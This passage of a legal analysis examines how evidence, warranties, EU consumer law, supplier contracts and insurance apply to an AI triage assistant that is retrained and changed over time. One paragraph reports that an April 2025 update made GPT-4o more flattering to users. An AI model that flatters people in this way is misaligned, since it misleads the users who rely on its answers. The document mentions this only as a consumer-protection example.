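Getting such records can take litigation. In Mobley's case, the parties have fought over bias tests and applicants' data. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* covers that dispute. The triage provider may not even have a working copy of version 14 if its supplier has withdrawn the language model. Its supply contract should therefore allow the parties to rerun old versions in a dispute.

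Orders to delete models could destroy the same evidence. If a regulator makes the provider delete version 14 because the provider used patient records unlawfully, a patient whom the model under-ranked loses the best means of showing what it did. The regulator could instead ban all commercial use and leave one sealed copy with an independent custodian until the time limit for claims has passed. The people whose records the provider misused might reasonably object, since the model would still exist and might contain traces of their data.

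## Warranties and insurance for a system that keeps changing

A hospital can settle some questions about later versions before anything goes wrong. It can require a warranty from the provider on how well the triage assistant will work, and either of them can buy insurance against the remaining losses. But both contracts describe the assistant as it was on a particular day, and the provider retrains it within a month.

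### Promises about delivery and promises about the future

A seller can promise that a product is sound on delivery, or that it will keep working for a stated time. Under American law, the type of promise affects when the buyer's time to sue starts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, for the sale of goods, though courts may not apply it to software that a hospital only uses over the internet. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-725*, a buyer has four years to sue, normally starting on delivery, even if the buyer doesn't know about the breach. But if the warranty explicitly extends to future performance and the buyer has to wait for that performance to discover the breach, the four years start when the buyer discovers it or should have done.

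Suppose an American hospital receives the assistant on 10 January 2027 with one of these promises:

- The assistant finds at least 90% of urgent patients.
- Until 10 January 2032, the assistant will find at least 90% of urgent patients in every quarter.

The assistant finds 93% on delivery, but a bad retraining in spring 2030 lowers this to 88%. The provider has kept the first promise, which was true on the day of delivery, but has broken the second. If the hospital notices the drop at once, it can sue until spring 2034. If the assistant had instead found only 88% from the start, and the hospital had first measured this in March 2031, the provider would have broken the first promise, but the hospital's time to sue would have run out two months earlier.

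A hospital with nothing in writing about later performance is in the weaker position. The law adds implied warranties to a sale, such as that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but according to the *Sales and Leases Outline (First Edition)*, a teaching text, these don't explicitly extend to future performance. The parties can agree to shorten the four-year period to as little as one year, but they can't lengthen it.

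The four-year limit partly reflects how long businesses keep records. In *Nationwide Insurance v. General Motors*, a Pennsylvania case reproduced by Cetient, the court cites the commercial benefit of allowing both sides to destroy their records reasonably soon. That benefit is smaller for a provider that also sells in the EU, where patients may need evidence about old versions for ten years or more.

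The hospital could argue that each monthly release is a new delivery with its own warranty. This seems reasonable for an upgrade that the hospital orders and pays for, but less so for one that arrives automatically under a subscription. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would not help the hospital when a change in its patients makes the assistant perform worse between releases.

### Consumer subscriptions in the EU

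EU consumer law gives subscribers a legal guarantee that covers the whole period of supply, even if their contract doesn't include one. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies to digital content and services that traders supply to consumers. It protects someone who pays privately for a chat assistant, but not the triage assistant's buyers, because it excludes healthcare and a hospital isn't a consumer.

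If the contract provides for continuous supply, the service must conform to the contract throughout. It must have the features the trader promised and the quality people can reasonably expect of that type of service, taking the trader's advertising into account. The trader must supply the updates needed to keep the service in conformity. If a fault appears during the contract, the trader has to prove that the service conformed. For a single purchase, the trader has this burden for only one year. A contract can't take these rights away in advance.

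Under the directive, a trader may make a change that goes beyond keeping the service in conformity only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to cancel free of charge. The consumer cannot cancel on this ground if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms.

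In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. A paying subscriber in the EU could have argued that the service had fallen below reasonable expectations, or that OpenAI had made an optional change without explaining it. Neither argument depends on whether GPT-4o was still the same model. But the subscriber would have gained little, because OpenAI began to restore the old version within days, which is the remedy the directive puts first. If the service was worth half as much for four days of a €20 monthly subscription, a price reduction would come to about €1.33.

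### What the model supplier promises

The triage provider is a business, so its rights against its model supplier depend mostly on their contract. Suppliers of hosted models often offer both a dated name for one fixed version, called a snapshot, and a general name that they can switch to a newer version. A provider that builds on the general name has more or less agreed in advance to a swap of the language model (change C).

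A vendor that offers a snapshot promises a particular version, so the contract should specify the serving software, numerical precision and default settings as well as the weights.

The supplier can also withdraw a snapshot. When OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, the proposed end date was 76 days away. If the triage provider received 76 days' notice and owed its hospitals 30 days' warning of a new model, it would have 46 days to choose a replacement, train it on hospital data and test it. A provider that has promised hospitals the same model for three years needs a supply contract that lasts at least as long.

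A supplier's broad right to change the service can make its other promises nearly worthless. A business customer can ask for roughly what the consumer directive provides: a stated reason, advance notice, and a right to leave without paying for the remaining term. For a medical product, the customer should also ask for time to run the old and new models side by side.

If the provider trains the supplier's model further, the supplier has good reason to exclude the trained version from its warranty, because it tested the model before that training. But a blanket exclusion would also excuse faults that were already in the supplier's model. A fairer clause would keep the supplier responsible for any fault that also appears when the parties run the same cases through the snapshot from before the provider's training. The provider also has to repeat its training and tests when the supplier retires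 the base model, since the trained version is built on it.

### Three warranties for the triage assistant

The provider could base its promise to the hospital on any of the three definitions.

| Basis | What the provider promises | What the promise leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The hospital will run release 14, with the components in an attached list, and release 14 passed the attached tests | Changed patients, a recalibrated risk score, and every later release until the parties attach a new list |
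| Envelope | Every change will be of a listed kind and will pass the listed tests before it reaches the hospital | Harm that the tests don't measure, and any decline that happens without a release |
| Behaviour | In every quarter, the assistant will find at least 90% of urgent patients and stay below a set rate of false alarms | Rare failures, poor results for a small group of patients, and new actions such as booking scans |

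The version warranty costs the provider least, and the hospital can prove a breach by comparing hashes. But it is of little use to a hospital that wants the assistant updated as its patients change. Under the envelope warranty, the provider promises diligence, so a release that passes every agreed test and still performs badly does not breach it.

The behavioural warranty is the only one of the three that pays when the assistant's performance declines and nobody is to blame, but it is also the hardest to write. Suppose the warranty promises that the assistant will find 90% of urgent patients, its true rate is 91%, and the hospital checks 200 urgent patients each quarter. The measured rate will fall below 90% by chance about a quarter of the time, so the provider would owe compensation about once a year even though the assistant meets the promise. The parties could use a larger sample, or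 the provider could pay only after two bad quarters in a row. The provider will probably also want to exclude outbreaks, when the hospital would most like the warranty to apply.

All three need a clause on changes made by the hospital. Sellers like to cancel the whole warranty once a customer has altered the product. That would be harsh if the hospital lowered the urgency cut-off (change B) and the assistant then lost its stored notes for an unrelated reason. The clause should exclude only losses to which the hospital's change could have contributed. This is easy to decide for the lost notes, but if the hospital added a tool whose description might alter the urgency scores, somebody would have to rerun the cases without the tool to find out.

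### What the insurer needs to know

A warranty makes the provider pay for its own failures, and an insurer can take over part of that cost. Under the *Insurance Contract Act 2008 (Germany)* (2016, English translation), an insurer undertakes to "cover a certain risk". The policy therefore has to describe the risk, and the insurer relies on the customer for most of the description.

The UK Parliament's *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of the risk before the contract begins. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a prudent insurer would take the risk, or on what terms. The business ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal, which can include information that other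 people hold. The triage provider should therefore disclose its monthly retraining, the system's memory, the supplier's right to replace the model, and any poor test results, even those only the engineers have seen.

If the provider leaves something out, the insurer has a remedy only if it shows that it would have refused the contract or set different terms. If the omission was an honest mistake and the insurer would have charged a higher premium, the Act lets it reduce each claim payment in proportion. For example, if the provider paid £40,000 but would have paid £50,000 had it mentioned the memory, the insurer can pay 80% of each claim, or £240,000 on a claim for £300,000.

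This duty applies before the contract is made, and the provider doesn't generally have to report each later update. In *Scottish Coal v RSA* (2008), the insurers argued that an inspection clause obliged a mining company to keep disclosing its plans during the policy. The judge disagreed, holding that extending the duty this way would need "the clearest language". Most business policies run for a year, and the provider has to make a new fair presentation at each renewal. Twelve retrainings may therefore pass before the insurer gets an updated description, unless the policy requires notice sooner or the provider asks to vary the cover.

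An insurer that learns about an undisclosed change should also be careful about extending the policy, because a court may treat the extension as a choice to keep the contract in force. The judge in the mining case ruled this way because the insurers had extended the policy for a higher premium when they already knew what the company hadn't told them.

### Greater risk and different risk

Under English law, an insurer stays liable between renewals if the customer merely makes a loss more likely, but stops being liable if the customer changes the nature of the risk, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Policy terms affecting increase of risk*.

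Insurers have tried to contract out of this with limited success. *Kausar v Eagle Star* (LLR: Insurance & Reinsurance, 1996) concerned a shop policy under which the customer had to report any change that increased the risk, and had no cover until the insurer agreed in writing. Lord Justice Staughton said that, read literally, the clause would end cover as soon as a hurricane appeared on the weather forecast. Lord Justice Saville held that the clause only restated the general rule. An insurer takes a premium in return for bearing the risk of loss, and the loss is still covered even if the insurer misjudged that risk.

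The judge in *Scottish Coal* followed this reasoning. The company had mined through a cross-cut, an existing passage about twice as high as the coal seam, and the roof fell in. Its policy would end if there was any "material change in the original risk", and the insurers argued that they had insured only conventional mining. The policy covered damage from impact underground, including from a roof fall, and the judge held that the risk of impact was the same risk even though the cross-cut may well have made a fall more likely.

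Estates Gazette's *Ansari v New India Assurance Ltd* describes a case with the opposite outcome. A landlord told his insurer that his building had automatic sprinklers. Someone later turned them off indefinitely at the water main, and the building burned. Under its terms, the policy ended if the facts the landlord had stated changed materially. The Court of Appeal read this to mean a change that took the risk outside what both sides could reasonably have contemplated when the insurer issued the policy, and it held that turning the sprinklers off indefinitely was such a change. According to Pinsent Masons, the first judge had also found that the landlord knew the sprinklers were off.

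In triage, the closest equivalent to a sprinkler is the nurse who can overrule the assistant. Suppose the provider's policy is based on a statement that a nurse reviews every low score, and the provider then sells a version that sends those patients to the waiting room without review. The insurer would have a good argument that this is no longer the risk it accepted, even if the model is more accurate. A single night without a nurse would be much less likely to end the cover.

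Monthly retraining (change A) should rarely do so. If the insurer knew about it at the start, both sides foresaw that some releases would be worse than others. The same probably applies to notes in memory (D), if the provider disclosed the memory. Another firm's recalibration of the risk score (F) resembles the hurricane, since it comes from outside and makes a loss more likely.

Whether insurance covers the tool that books scans (E) depends on the policy's wording. If the policy covers "errors in urgency scores", an unnecessary scan was never insured, whether or not the system has changed. If it covers any injury the assistant causes, the provider can argue, as the mining company did, that the tool only makes an insured event more likely. A precise description protects the insurer here, but it can hurt the provider elsewhere. For example, if a policy names the supplier's model, replacing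 that model counts as a change in the stated facts.

Lawyers can't predict these outcomes with much confidence. Mills & Reeve's *Alteration of risk* (2019) found much confusion about what "material" means in such clauses and noted that no judgment had given guidelines. Insurers of AI systems would do better to list the changes they care about and state the consequences of each.

### Missed tests and suspended cover

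An insurer can also make the provider promise to do something, such as test every release. Insurance lawyers call this promise a warranty too, although here the buyer of the insurance makes it. Before the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a single breach permanently ended the insurer's liability. Under the Act, a breach only suspends cover until the provider puts it right.

Suppose the provider must test the assistant by the first of each month. It misses the 1 March deadline, and the assistant passes a late test on 20 March. If the assistant ranks a patient too low on 10 March, the insurer doesn't have to pay, even if the harm appears only in May, because what matters under the Act is when the cause occurred. If it ranks a patient too low on 25 March, the provider should be covered again. The provider can never meet a deadline that has passed, so the Act treats the breach as remedied once the risk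 is "essentially the same" as the parties originally contemplated. This is another legal test of sameness, one that compares risks rather than files or versions. If the provider retrained the model between the two dates, passing the same test would be good evidence that the risk had returned to what it was originally.

Under another section of the Act, the insurer can't rely on a missed test if the provider shows that missing it couldn't have increased the risk of the loss in the circumstances in which it occurred. This could protect a provider that skipped a test of accuracy for elderly patients and then claimed for the theft of a laptop with patient records. The section doesn't apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole. Insurers can also write stricter terms into a business policy if they meet the Act's transparency requirements.

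### The German rules

Under German law, by contrast, an increase in risk has consequences even if the risk is of the same kind. A decision of the Federal Court of Justice on Omnilex (2014) sets out the basic rule that, after applying for cover, the customer may not increase the risk, or let someone else increase it, without the insurer's consent. The rule applies only if the customer knows of the circumstances that increase the risk. CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany* explains that if the risk grows in some other way, the customer must tell the insurer without undue delay after learning of it.

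The statute's next sections, whose official English headings appear on Gesetze im Internet, deal with termination, higher premiums and the insurer's release from liability. An immaterial increase in risk doesn't count, nor does one the parties evidently meant to insure. The customer also keeps its cover for a particular loss if it proves that the increase in risk didn't cause that loss.

English and German law would treat an unannounced model swap differently. Suppose the triage provider discovers in May that its supplier's new model misses more cases of sepsis. In England, the provider could usually say nothing until renewal, unless the policy clearly required notice. In Germany, it would have to report the swap promptly, and the insurer could raise the premium or end the contract. If a patient then sued over a fault in the screen that displays the scores, the German insurer would still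 have to pay, because the new model did not contribute to the harm.

For a system that changes every month, the German approach gives the insurer better information, but it could produce many notices about trivial updates. The parties can avoid most of these notices by agreeing at the start that planned retraining is part of the insured risk.

### Policies tied to repeated testing

Some insurance for AI agents now depends on a certificate that customers must keep renewing. When the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025, it compared itself to the car insurers that had built crash-test standards. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," its founder told Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers an agent's security, safety and reliability. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a reason to repeat the tests is that an agent's behaviour can change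 with its context, its tools and the responses of other systems.

Fin's vendor page *AIUC-1 Certification* says that a certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that the standard expects internal tests before the company deploys any change that needs formal review or approval. If the triage provider released a version every week and treated each one as routine, about 13 releases would pass between outside tests. A fault equally likely to appear on any day would then wait an average of about six and a half weeks for the next outside test.

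The best-known policy linked to the standard belongs to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. LRQA, an assurance firm that works with AIUC, repeats the claim that this was the world's first insurance for AI voice agents and that AIUC-1 certification "unlocked" it. AI News reports that certification requires more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. These claims come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and the number of simulations doesn't show how well the agent performed. Even if it passed all 5,000 and they resembled real calls, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million calls.

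AIUC has been more specific about which changes matter. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, proposes a list of changes that should lead a bank to reassess an AI system. These include a new model version or further training, changes to prompts, tools, permissions and memory, a shift in the data the system receives, and a decline in performance. The list would cover nearly all of the six changes to the triage assistant. If the bank can show which parts of a system a change doesn't affect, AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the rest. A change that takes the system outside its "approved operating envelope" should make the bank reconsider whether to use it at all.

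This is an envelope-based definition, and it covers much more than an FDA change plan because it includes changes that nobody made. It is also advice to regulators rather than the wording of an insurance policy. If an insurer copied the list into a contract and ended cover whenever a listed change occurred, an English court might well read the clause as narrowly as the one in *Kausar*, because the incoming data would shift almost every week. A more workable clause would give the customer perhaps 30 days to report a listed change and keep existing functions covered in the meantime. New functions would stay uninsured until the insurer had seen tests of them.

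A buyer who relies on someone else's certificate should check which model version, tools and data it covers. A hospital that connects its own scan-booking tool to the system is running a configuration that nobody certified, even though the provider's certificate is still valid.

### Drift cover and AI exclusions

Liability insurance pays when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. Performance cover is closer to a behavioural warranty, since the insurer pays the customer when measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. A hospital could use the money to pay extra nurses while the provider repairs the assistant.

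The insurer has to decide whether to cover declines in performance that follow an update. Covering them gives the provider less reason to test its releases carefully, but covering only drift means every claim can turn into a dispute about the cause. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% in the same month as a retraining and an outbreak. To find the cause, the parties can run the previous version on the new patients. If that version also scores 90%, the patients have changed and the insurer should pay. If it still scores 95%, the retraining caused the decline. The policy should therefore require the provider to keep the previous version working, which the provider can do only if its supplier still offers the model.

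An insurer may also exclude AI from an ordinary liability policy. An update can then bring a product within the exclusion without any change to the policy. Suppose a hospital's triage tool uses a fixed scoring formula, and the hospital's liability policy excludes losses from generative AI. If the provider adds a language model to read the intake notes, the hospital loses cover for mistakes in that step, even though it sees the same screen as before. The rule that a greater risk stays insured wouldn't help, because an exclusion depends on what caused the loss.

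A separate AI policy could fill the gap, but only if it covers what the ordinary policy excludes. If the ordinary policy excludes all AI and the AI policy covers only the certified configuration, neither covers a loss caused by an uncertified update. The hospital could ask the AI insurer to cover new versions provisionally until the next scheduled test, with a lower limit on claims. The insurer would probably charge for that, and it would have good reason to refuse if the update let the assistant do something new.
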